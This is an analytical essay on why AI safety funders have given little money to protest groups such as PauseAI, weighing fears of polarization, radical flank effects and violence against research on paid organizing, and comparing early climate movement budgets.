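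Another worry is that protest may take too long. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a longtime campaigner on inequality and emissions writes that fights against the combined power of governments and corporations are slow at best, and that "we likely do not have time for slow going." British abolitionists, whom Miller admires, formed their first committee in 1787 and took two decades to win the 1807 ban on the slave trade.

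But insider work is slow too, as Muehlhauser concedes with the words "for years". If superintelligence is close, funders should prefer whatever can work quickly, and protest sometimes does. For example, protesters against the ACTA treaty got the Polish government to suspend ratification within weeks.

The same essay warns that AI safety will be "in a lot of trouble" if it becomes a left-versus-right issue, and says this is almost inevitably happening. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that some people in the field are dismissive of the public, but she considers the fear of polarization a more reasonable objection. PauseAI US shares that fear. The fear of polarization is a good reason to avoid funding partisan protests, and perhaps a reason to fund a bipartisan group before a partisan one fills the gap.

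Some doubts concern particular people. Elmore has told members of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff, that they are complicit in the danger and that she doesn't need them. Several readers who liked her cause said this pushed them away, though at least one thought her tone would attract people tired of the movement's culture and professionalization.

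The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and setting fire to them. Transformer reports that Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. A funder who remembers this will be careful about whom to support. But doubts about one organizer are a reason to look for another, and they can't explain why organizing as a whole got so little funding.

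### Losing control of the message

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest argument against organizing the public. Leicht thinks people join a movement for a few vague ideas and specific demands, and then treat any change to those demands as a betrayal. AI safety needs to keep changing its demands because nobody knows yet which rules will work. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have nothing workable to ask for now.

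Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying. An AI safety movement has no comparable way to check whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so its leaders would find it hard to justify a new demand, and Leicht expects more popular causes, such as dislike of big corporations, to take the movement over.

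The February 2026 march in London partly supports his view. One marcher, who went because they believed superintelligence would kill everyone, heard speeches against monopolies and nuclear reactors for data centers, and thought that general hostility to big technology companies had drowned out the warnings about extinction. PauseAI says that at the assembly afterward, people who had come because of present harms arrived on their own at its demand for a pause, but the marcher remembers people at one table all agreeing that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

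Miller accepts some of this to get larger marches. He has argued that anyone who will march only with well-informed people who agree with them is choosing small marches.

A pause is also a more durable demand than Leicht allows, because it doesn't have to depend on a technical threshold and PauseAI can keep asking for it whichever model comes out next. One of his readers added that populist movements often survive a change of demands, giving the example of Brexit, where much of the coalition later regrouped under the same leader with new demands. The reader still doubted that this produces good policy.

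Leicht's other main worry is astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed ordinary people really opposed it. If AI safety donors had been building a movement on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the opposition as bought.

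This may be right about that vote. But David Sacks was already accusing donors of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI when almost none of their money went to protest groups. Funders have suffered much of the reputational damage of backing a movement, even though they stayed out of organizing and have no movement to show for it.

Leicht supports some public campaigning. He recommends narrow groups that speak for young people, workers or artists, and he told a critic that he objects to funders building a movement, not to citizens joining one. His article came out after years of low spending, so it can't have caused most of it.

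### The critics and Elmore's accusation

Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) argue the other side in a Social Change Lab report, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* They describe most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". They argue that social movements may suit AI well because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably, and that movements could press companies and politicians for the caution the public already wants.

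Social Change Lab also described resistance to AI as scattered and local in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence. The article mistakenly cites San Francisco among the cities that activists forced to ban facial recognition by using the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom the technology misidentified. San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, and police arrested Williams in January 2020.

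Some insiders agree with the broader criticism. Transformer reports that in a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes, and being too insular was among the most common answers. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that the field had put too much weight on fundraising and back-room deals. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organization had worked on activism or coalition-building, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of.

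Elmore says that effective altruists would not come to her protests and then cited the protests' small size as a reason to dismiss a pause. There is some indirect evidence that they stayed away. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that more people work in AI safety than have pledged to march on Washington, even though pledging takes almost no effort.

On the other hand, PauseAI US did very well when effective altruists voted on where to send donations in 2024, though it narrowly missed the prize money. Elmore replies that she objects to the core of the movement in the San Francisco Bay Area, not to its ordinary members. She names nobody who stayed home and then complained about the turnout, so the second half of her claim is supported only by her word.

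Her most serious allegation is that Open Philanthropy lied to her about its reasons in 2023 and was really protecting Anthropic. She has offered no document or witness to support it. The two organizations do have close ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

But Jaan Tallinn was an early investor too, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported PauseAI US, so a stake in Anthropic evidently doesn't stop a donor from paying for pause protests. In a post that was not a reply to Elmore, Muehlhauser gave examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees publicly criticizing AI companies. He then had to withdraw two of them because Open Philanthropy had never funded the journalists' publication. The list suggests that his employer tolerated criticism of the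 companies. But tolerating criticism is much less than funding a campaign to halt the companies' main work, so the ties are still a good reason to want a fuller explanation.

### How small marches and small budgets sustain each other

The problem Elmore describes is circular, because funders wait for large crowds that groups may need funding to organize. Suppose that a funder will give $2 million a year to any protest group that can bring out 1,000 people. A group with $200,000 brings out 300, so it gets nothing, and next year it brings out 300 again. That turnout doesn't show whether $2 million would have produced a march of 3,000 or 350, and the funder never finds out because its rule rejects the group in either case.

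Some evidence suggests that donors think this way. One donor who studied the research on protests wrote in 2025 that the lack of traction so far counted slightly against PauseAI US, though he still planned to give it $40,000. A new movement can't prove that it will work, and Akshyae Singh, who runs a program for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely do anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will.

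The circle can be broken. Some funders gave money anyway, and a shocking event or many small donors could also break it. AI safety funders also know how to break it when they want to. The research group Timaeus started on a small grant before it had any results, and far larger funding followed. A funder could treat protest groups the same way, by making a trial grant large enough to show an effect and deciding in advance what would count as success.

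However, the circle explains small marches only if more money would make them larger. If almost everyone willing to march already does, a funder who follows the rule is right to turn these groups away, and their budgets are small because demand is low.

### What disruptive protest does to moderate groups

Funders also have to consider whether protesters will harm others working on AI safety. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support or funding for its moderate ones. It can be positive, if the extreme groups draw attention to the issue or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people did.

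Which group counts as the radical flank depends on whom it is compared with. PauseAI is moderate next to Stop AI, whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors, but a research institute that wants meetings with senators may see PauseAI as the radical flank.

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, the sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) collected figures on the outside income of seven major American civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. As more militant activists became prominent, white donors, foundations and corporations gave much more to moderate groups such as the National Urban League. Outside support for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality collapsed after they turned to Black Power in 1966. Donors apparently moved toward the moderates because the radicals alarmed them.

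His figures can't rule out other causes, since foundations were growing more interested in poverty and race in those years and the moderates had won some famous victories. But donors didn't abandon the whole movement, as they would have if fear of association had dominated.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, about animal rights and climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate faction, along with a description of another faction whose tactics or aims were either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate faction more when the other one used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

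In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues found a similar result outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, which opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

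An increase of 2.6 points is small, and the United Nations held its yearly climate conference in the same weeks, which may have helped environmental groups in general. The research is also less independent than it looks, because Simpson worked on both studies, and Ostarek and Rogers, who co-wrote the motorway study, also wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI.

The results are much worse for the groups that do the disrupting. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property than when they protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. This held largely regardless of their politics, and it happened because they identified less with the protesters.

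These findings are compatible, because a group that blocks a road tends to lose support for itself, while a more moderate group may gain some. The danger for funders is that the cause itself loses support, which would hurt everybody. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate, and he doubts it would if the same donors funded both. His objection is reasonable but untested, since neither set of experiments told people that rival factions shared a donor.

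Almost none of this counts against lawful marches. *The activist's dilemma* compared extreme protests with mild ones, and the extreme ones looked worse. In *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) found that Democrats gained 1.6% to 2.5% of the presidential vote in counties near nonviolent protests. He also estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans.

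Wasow studied protests in a huge national movement that often met with violent repression, so we can't infer much from his numbers about 300 people walking past Google's offices. Critics of PauseAI worry that many bystanders will first hear of extinction risk from such a march and dismiss it as a crank idea. That could happen, but a march too small for most people to notice can't do much damage to national opinion.

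### Violence near the AI protests

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that an activist had allegedly made. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law.

A more serious case followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", according to Transformer. Police also arrested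 two people over a shooting at Altman's house within the next 48 hours, but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

Anyone can join a public forum, and 34 messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged the attack. But because of them, news stories about the attack mentioned PauseAI, and Leicht had warned funders about this kind of association seven months earlier. A funder who had given PauseAI a large grant would have had to answer questions that month.

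Transformer argues that organizing makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something else to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is fair, but the suspect in the Altman case had found an organized group and allegedly turned to violence anyway. Two incidents are too few to show whether groups like PauseAI restrain more people than they provoke.

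The attack did no visible harm to public support for caution. In polls, about the same share of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly in September 2026 as in February. Two polls by different organizations could easily miss a small drop, or one that lasted only a few weeks, but they make a large and lasting backlash unlikely.

No published study seems to have measured how an AI protest changed anyone's opinion. The closest is a March 2026 experiment in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read messages about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

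This result suggests that PauseAI's main message attracts few people, as the low-demand explanation would predict. It also suggests that a movement that talks only about extinction, as some insiders want, would be small. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

Funders have been guessing for years about whether protest backfires while deciding where to put hundreds of millions of dollars, but a direct test would be fairly cheap. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to run message experiments, or $25,000 for a smaller version with about 1,500 participants. For a similar sum, researchers could show people news reports of a lawful AI march, a blockade, an attack or no protest, and then ask what they think of a pause, of PauseAI and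 of AI safety researchers.

### Explaining the choice and justifying it

If funders avoided organizing because they feared a backlash, that fear explains the low spending, whether or not protests would have backfired. The second premise of the low-investment argument requires only that the fear kept funders away, and the evidence mostly supports that.

Whether the funders were right depends on facts they did not have. They would have been right if extra organizers could not have brought out many more people, or if larger marches would have hurt the cause. They could also have been right to turn down a weak group in 2023 and wrong to spend so little in 2025, when giving had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year, more than enough for both research and a serious trial of organizing.

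Some of the people who shaped the insider approach have since begun appealing to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote their book for a general audience, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026. Their change weakens the claim that understanding the technology leads people to prefer insider work. The earlier approach may still have been right when they chose it, because AI was much less familiar to the public then.

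## Whether paid organizing produces larger protests

More money for organizing would probably make AI protests larger, as the third premise of the low-investment argument claims, but it is very hard to say by how much. Nobody seems to have given organizing money to randomly chosen AI groups and measured protest turnout, but researchers have tested parts of the process in other movements.

### From a budget to a crowd

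Protest groups spend most of their money on salaries, so paid organizing usually starts with an organizer asking people to come to a protest. Suppose she has 1,000 hours a year for recruiting and talks to three people an hour. If 10% of those 3,000 people promise to come and 40% of them keep the promise, she adds 120 marchers. If only 1% promise, she adds 12. At a salary of $75,000, roughly what PauseAI US budgets per person, each extra marcher costs $625 in the first case and $6,250 in the second. The recruiting numbers are invented, but they show how much an organizer's value depends on demand for protest.

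An organizer could make a march larger by training local leaders. If she trains 20 people and each brings 15 friends, the march grows by more than 300 people. This is PauseAI's plan, but it fails if the leaders quit or have already brought all the friends who are interested.

Paying for buses helps people who want to attend a protest but live far away. But buses can leave half empty, and some of the passengers would otherwise have gone to a rally closer to home. A big march also needs permits, stewards and insurance, but these don't attract protesters.

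Publicity reaches more people than an organizer can, but many people who hear about a march don't go. The flyers for the San Francisco march in March 2026 seem to have brought in few strangers.

### Being asked

*Process and Protest* (Schussman and Soule, 2005) used data from the American Citizen Participation Survey to compare three explanations of why some people protest: that they have the time and freedom to do it, that they are more interested in politics, and that they have ties to people or groups who might recruit them. Being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of protesting.

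This fits the low-investment explanation, since organizers are paid to ask people to protest. But organizers don't ask people at random. Suppose 20% of a town's committed activists and 1% of everyone else would march whether or not anyone asked them. If organizers ask only the activists, people who were asked will be 20 times as likely to march, even though asking had no effect. Statistical controls for political interest reduce this problem, but they can't remove it if organizers know things about their friends that a survey doesn't measure.

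Turnout also depends on who asks people to attend. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes mobilization as spreading through personal networks, and notes that earlier research found being asked by someone you know to be a key factor in whether people take part. A paid stranger may therefore be much less effective than a volunteer who invites her roommates. If so, money would increase turnout mostly by helping volunteers invite people they know.

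### Paying students to visit a march

An experiment in Hong Kong avoids the problem of organizers choosing whom to ask. People there marched for political rights every 1 July, the anniversary of the 1997 handover to China. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues studied 849 students at one university before and after the 2017 and 2018 marches, which each drew around 50,000 people.

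The researchers offered about 45% of the students, chosen at random, HK$350 (about $45) to spend five minutes at the 2017 march collecting information about the size of the crowd. They didn't pay for attendance itself because doing so might have attracted people very different from ordinary protesters. To check whether receiving money changed people's behavior by itself, they made another 20% a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations the following weekend, and found that the money made no visible difference.

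Only about 1% of the students who were not offered payment marched in 2017. The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points, a large effect, but nearly nine in ten of the students who received it still did not march. The payments were about $50 per extra marcher. At that rate, the combined yearly budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US would cover 10,000 marchers, but paying them would confirm critics' accusations of astroturfing.

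More importantly, students who received the payment offer in 2017 were still about 5 percentage points more likely to march in 2018, when nobody was paying, because going once led some of them to go again.

This lasting effect depended on how many classmates also got the offer. The researchers had sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by major and year, and varied the share of each group that got the offer. In groups where 75% got it, those students were about 8 percentage points more likely to march in 2018 than their classmates without the offer. In groups where half got it, the difference was about 3 points. Where almost nobody else got it, there was no lasting increase. Students in the 75% groups who got the offer also made more new or closer friendships with politically active people, and those who planned to march in 2018 were much more likely to do so.

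An organizer could get this effect by recruiting less than 75% of a class. The percentages refer to students in the study, and only 10% to 20% of undergraduates answered its surveys, so 75% of a group may have been about one in ten of the students in that major and year.

The evidence for the lasting effect is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only about 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018, and a few more or fewer in one type of group would change the pattern. Hong Kong's movement was also already large and well known, while someone who attends an AI march may find no second march nearby. The researchers paid participants, so they didn't test what happens when a group hires organizers.

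Some of the same economists had earlier found that Hong Kong students were less likely to protest when they expected a high turnout, because they treated protest as a task that others could do for them. This complicates the idea that people stay home because they expect a small crowd. If Americans reacted to an AI march in the same way, promising a crowd of 100,000 could put some of them off. Friends may affect turnout differently from strangers because they make a march more fun and easier to get to, rather than only making a person's own attendance seem less necessary.

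### Rain on the Tea Party

In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to study whether a large first protest helps a movement grow. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party held rallies in 542 of the 2,758 counties in the study, drawing between 440,000 and 810,000 people in total. It rained in 588 of the counties, and after adjusting for how often it usually rains in each one, the researchers could treat rain that day as random.

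Rain cut attendance at the 2009 Tea Party rallies roughly in half. A year later, counties that had been dry on the day of those rallies had about twice as many people at their Tea Party rallies as similar counties where it had rained. They also had about 13% more local organizers, measured by profiles on the websites of Tea Party groups. Other researchers who interviewed activists had found that people often started local groups with strangers they met at a rally, which may explain why the effect lasted.

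But Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who came, or kept reporters away. In either case, some of the later growth would have come from a better or more visible rally rather than a larger one. The study supports the claim that a large first rally leads to more protest, but because good weather brought the extra people, it doesn't support the claim that money can produce a large first rally.

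Both studies can give a rough idea of how long a boost lasts. If 100 extra people come to one yearly march, and r is the number of extra people at the next one for each extra person at the last, then the total over many years is:

total = 100 ÷ (1 − r)

| Where | Extra marchers a year later, for every 100 extra | Total over many years, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, all students with the offer | 47 | about 190 |
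| Hong Kong, groups where 75% got the offer | about 80 | about 500 |
| Tea Party counties | 79 | about 480 |

Nobody measured these rates beyond one year, so the totals are only illustrations. All three estimated rates are below 100 extra marchers the next year for every 100 this year, so a boost adds up to more than its original effect over time but fades unless something else brings in new people. A movement would grow without further help only if the rate were above 100. This is possible for the Tea Party, whose estimate has a margin of error from about 25 to 134.

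### When the crowd comes before the money

Richer groups may hold larger protests even if money doesn't increase turnout, because large protests attract donors. The Tea Party rallies are an example of this reverse causation. In counties where it didn't rain on the day of the rallies, attendance was higher, and people gave about 16% more to a Tea Party political committee during the rest of 2009 and 14% more in 2010. Donations can't affect the weather, so the larger rallies must have come first. The increase in donations was only about $1.70 per extra protester, far too little to pay for recruiting another, although this counts only one committee.

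The civil rights movement is the most important case against the third premise, because McCarthy and Zald had credited outside money with part of the rise in Black protest. Jenkins and Eckert (1986) checked this by comparing newspaper records of protests with funding records. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on social movements, they found that protest came before outside funding. The money went mainly to moderate organizations, and it fell after 1973, by which time disruptive protest had already declined. Haines's finding that moderate groups gained donors as militants became prominent is consistent with this order.

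*Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli's conclusion that foundations mostly reacted to protest that communities had started themselves. But it reports that three foundations were already funding social movements in the early 1950s, and that some of this money paid to train organizers at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. A small training grant could easily have a larger effect than its size suggests, and a comparison of yearly totals would barely show it.

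The civil rights movement could also draw on Black churches, which gave it leaders, meeting places and a large group of people to recruit from. Their congregations had paid for all of this long before any foundation got involved. Late foundation funding therefore shows only that a movement can grow without foundations if it already has strong organizations. AI protesters lack such organizations, and PauseAI would have to build them almost from nothing.

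The frequency of protest also varied with conditions that organizers did not control. In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) found that protest was more frequent when the income gap between Black and white Americans was wider, when more soldiers were dying in Vietnam, and when civil rights had strong allies among northern Democrats. These results count against the assumption that there is always enough discontent to support a protest movement, and they suggest that the same organizing budget would bring out more people in some years than in others.

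### Grants that lead to office work

Even if money makes a protest group bigger, it may not make its protests bigger. A group can spend a grant on recruiting "paper members", who donate but never meet or march. Staff also have to report to funders, so they may choose work that is easy to describe in a report.

*Organizational Issues*, a set of slides, summarizes Suzanne Staggenborg's research on American pro-choice groups, which found that hiring professionals made groups more stable in bad times but moved them toward conventional tactics. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the stronger claim in 1977 that organizations tame poor people's movements, which lose influence as their organizations grow. According to the slides, scholars accepted after a long debate that this taming happens but that organizations also sometimes help people win.

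Funders can cause this shift by preferring certain kinds of work. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Captures Social Movements* describes political scientist Megan Ming Francis's argument that the Garland Fund used its grants to steer the NAACP away from fighting racial violence and toward lawsuits over education. Those lawsuits eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, so the money achieved a great deal, though not through street protests. The Rockefeller Archive Center finds a similar preference in the Ford Foundation's civil rights grants from 1965 to 1970, which favored established groups working in education and law.

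The preference extends beyond civil rights. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that foundations favored older environmental groups and those that avoided protest, and that the top 20 recipients received more than half of all grants. An organizer writing in The Forge, a publication about organizing, recalls a press conference that seemed harmless but distracted from local ideas that everyone in the coalition thought would work better. The organizer calls the experience a "crash course" in how funders affect strategy.

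But grants don't always have this effect. Jenkins and Eckert found that some donors deliberately supported militant civil rights groups, and that funding did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant goals. Movements can also drift away from protest for other reasons, as the Tea Party did after 2009, when its organizers turned from rallies to fundraising and local groups. A funder who wants marches could reduce the risk by paying organizers' salaries over several years and judging the group by its turnout.

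### What more money could do for AI protest

These findings make it likely that early money would help if it reached people willing to march, but they don't establish a fixed cost per marcher. PauseAI's first new organizer would probably start with people who had already applied to volunteer, while a tenth would have to approach people who had never heard of the group. Turnout would then grow more slowly than the budget. But it could also grow faster than the budget for a while if new recruits made friends at the first march and brought them to the next. Fournes's prediction that ten times the resources would produce a large movement depends on this growth through friends outweighing the difficulty of recruiting strangers. The Hong Kong and Tea Party protests differ too much from AI protests for the studies of them to settle whether it would.

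How a group spends a grant may matter as much as the grant's size. The American Economic Association quotes Noam Yuchtman, one of the Hong Kong researchers, as saying that organizers who want long-term commitment should build it "through social groups". PauseAI US has spread a small staff across 25 states, which helps it lobby Congress but may leave many new recruits without friends in the movement. If a funder gave it $1 million and it recruited a few people in every state, many might come only once, and the funder could wrongly conclude that organizing doesn't work. Spending the money on a few campuses or neighborhoods in one city would be a better test, especially if the funder left similar places without organizers for comparison.

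## What money and staff the early climate movement had

Some of the best-known climate protest groups started with as little money as PauseAI, but in their second year, the three with known finances took in roughly 6 to 20 times what PauseAI spends in an average year. These groups could also draw on people, contacts and public knowledge that older organizations had spent decades building.

AI safety activists often treat the climate movement as a model. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Erik Hoel, who in 2023 told them to copy what works for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". A fair comparison requires groups of about the same age, because a mature organization's budget doesn't show what resources it started with.

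### Step It Up and 350.org

In January 2007, the writer Bill McKibben and six young people from Middlebury College in Vermont launched a campaign called Step It Up. It asked people across the United States to hold their own demonstrations on 14 April and demand that Congress cut carbon emissions by 80% by 2050. The organizers hoped for 100 events. Before the day, GOOD's *Students of change* counted more than 600 groups of demonstrators across every state but South Dakota. The final total was more than 1,400 events in all 50 states, according to Schlickeisen's *Step It Up campaign leads national demonstration*.

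The campaign had more than 230 events for each of its six organizers, who worked from an office in Burlington, Seven Days reports. Local volunteers must have done most of the work. The campaign's budget is unknown, but six people aged 22 or 23 can't have cost much.

Foundation money came later. In March 2008 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund gave $100,000 to Step It Up's next project, which became the international climate group 350.org. The grant is listed in *Rockefellers' 1Sky Unveils the New 350.org* (Morningstar, 2011), a hostile blog post that treats 350.org as a tool of wealthy elites. The post also lists $40,000 from another Rockefeller foundation in 2008 and, citing a report called Climate Shift, gives 350.org's 2009 income as $1,661,440. The income figure is second-hand, but at least one listed grant, $100,000 in June 2010, also appears in LittleSis, a database of links between powerful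 people and organizations.

In April 2011, 350.org merged with 1Sky, a richer climate campaign that had started with a $1 million pledge from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. By then, 1Sky had a team of 38, including 21 organizers. PauseAI and PauseAI US together had ten to fifteen paid staff at about the same age.

### Sunrise Movement

Sunrise is a group of young American activists who campaigned for the Green New Deal, a plan to create jobs while ending the use of fossil fuels. It launched in April 2017 and has two legal arms, a charity and an advocacy nonprofit. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement* cover only the advocacy arm, which took in $77,791 in 2017, $584,235 in 2018 and $3.8 million in 2019.

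Sunrise's charity and its advocacy arm together raised just under $1 million in 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Sunrise Movement is Shaking Up the Climate Debate* (2019). Foundations gave about 55% of that year's budget, individual donors 35%, and other nonprofits the rest. Sunrise had a team of 16 by January 2019. The advocacy arm reported no wages for 2018, so the charity presumably employed most of them.

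Much of Sunrise's money came after it became famous. On 13 November 2018, its members protested at the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, and the newly elected congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined them. Over about the next six weeks, Sunrise gained 90 new local groups and 1,140 monthly donors. If each donor gave $15 a month, they would give about $205,000 a year in total, as much as PauseAI spends in an average year. Sunrise's advocacy arm took in more than six times as much in 2019 as in 2018.

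Foundations helped Sunrise reach Pelosi's office. A few, including the Wallace Global Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund, had supported it from early on.

### Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 and became known for mass civil disobedience. It raised more than £2.5 million in 2019, the head of its finance team told the BBC in *I gave up a six-figure salary to join Extinction Rebellion*. Between March and September, donors who gave at least £5,000 each contributed £1.2 million, including £300,000 from the rock band Radiohead. An online appeal raised another £1 million from smaller donors.

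Extinction Rebellion's *Central Legal Defence Fund* (2019) raised £441,908 from 9,040 pledges, or about £49 per pledge. Pledging money for other people's lawyers is better evidence of commitment than answering a poll.

The Climate Emergency Fund, which started in 2019, pays for disruptive climate protest. That August it offered Extinction Rebellion $350,000 if other donors matched it, according to UK Fundraising's *Climate Emergency Fund pledges $350k to Extinction Rebellion, if others match it*. Donors had given just over £216,000, about three quarters of the target, with about a day left. Climate protesters therefore soon had a funder of their own, while none of the largest AI safety funders specializes in protest. The fund's budget isn't comparable with PauseAI's, because the fund makes grants rather than holding protests.

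Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, grew out of Greta Thunberg's one-person strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Her protest needed no staff and hardly any money, and the strikes grew very large within months. Later strikes needed stages, permits and coordinators, and it is unclear who paid for these.

### The same ages in the same dollars

The table gives amounts in 2025 dollars, roughly adjusted for US inflation by multiplying amounts from 2008 and 2009 by 1.5, those from 2017 and 2018 by 1.3, and those from 2019 by 1.25. Pounds are converted at $1.28. The climate figures are income, while the PauseAI figure is spending.

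| Group | Began | First calendar year | Second calendar year | Third calendar year | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step It Up | January 2007 | no figure found | continued as 350.org | | six young organizers and McKibben |
| 350.org | 2008 | at least $0.2 million | $2.5 million | no figure found | no early count found |
| Sunrise Movement | April 2017 | $0.1 million, advocacy arm only | just under $1.3 million | $4.8 million, advocacy arm only | 16 in January 2019 |
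| Extinction Rebellion UK | 2018 | no figure found | about $4 million | no figure found | no count found |
| Fridays for Future | August 2018 | no figure found | no figure found | no figure found | one student at first |
| Climate Emergency Fund | 2019 | no total found | no figure found | no figure found | no count found |
| PauseAI | 2023 | about $0.2 million | about $0.2 million | about $0.2 million | two contractors at one point, an executive team from December 2025 |

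PauseAI's entries are its yearly average, so they probably overstate what it spent at first.

Sunrise's advocacy arm had less money in 2017 than PauseAI has in an average year, though this leaves out the income of Sunrise's charity, which could make up the difference. Step It Up probably had about as little. In their second year, Sunrise had about 6 times PauseAI's average, 350.org about 12 times and Extinction Rebellion about 20 times. PauseAI US has a budget of nearly $300,000, but Sunrise still had more than twice as much in its second year as the two AI groups combined.

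The comparison also depends on when you start counting. Sunrise's charity existed before the movement did, as a small policy group called US Climate Plan. According to SourceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, its founders wrote their first plan in the summer of 2013 with a $30,000 grant and incorporated the charity in January 2014. InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* reports that its revenue in 2015 was $65,505. At three years old, the group was poor and had no mass following. US Climate Plan wasn't trying to hold mass protests, so those years don't show that protest groups need time, but a small group's first three years can be a bad guide to what it will become.

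The climate groups in the table are also there because they became famous. Other groups that started with $100,000 and a few volunteers must have disappeared without anyone recording their budgets. So the table shows that a group that starts with little money can grow into a large movement, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What the budgets leave out

McKibben was already well known when he joined Step It Up. Nearly twenty years earlier, he had written *The End of Nature*, the first popular book on climate change, according to Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act*. He recruited demonstrators through the environmental news site Grist, whose readers already cared about the subject. A new group would have had to pay to reach those readers, and might not have found them.

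Sunrise started with trained people. Its founders had worked on the campaign to get universities to sell their fossil fuel investments, and many of its organizers came from 350.org and similar groups, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, a profile by a conservative watchdog. 350.org had also given Sunrise money. William Lawrence, one of the founders, told Inside Philanthropy that many organizations had "trained and supported and coached and mentored" them over the years.

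Sunrise's accounts don't include the cost of that training. As a made-up example, suppose ten of its founders and early staff had each spent two years at an older group, earning $40,000 a year. Those groups would have paid $800,000 for experience that Sunrise got for free, nearly as much as Sunrise raised in 2018. A group with a small budget can therefore benefit from a lot of money spent by others.

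Sunrise's founders also had free office space from the Sierra Club and an environmental fund at Wesleyan University while they wrote their 2013 plan. The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, has a large membership. PauseAI has no equivalent among AI safety institutions, which mostly employ researchers and have no mass membership they could introduce to PauseAI.

The foundations had also funded climate work for decades. *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010* (Northrop and Bailey, 2010) reports that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund began making climate grants in 1984. It gave less than $1 million over the first eight years, mostly for basic research on science and policy. Those grants and others like them helped make climate change a subject that journalists covered and teachers taught, so by 2018 organizers didn't need to explain greenhouse gases to the students who joined school strikes.

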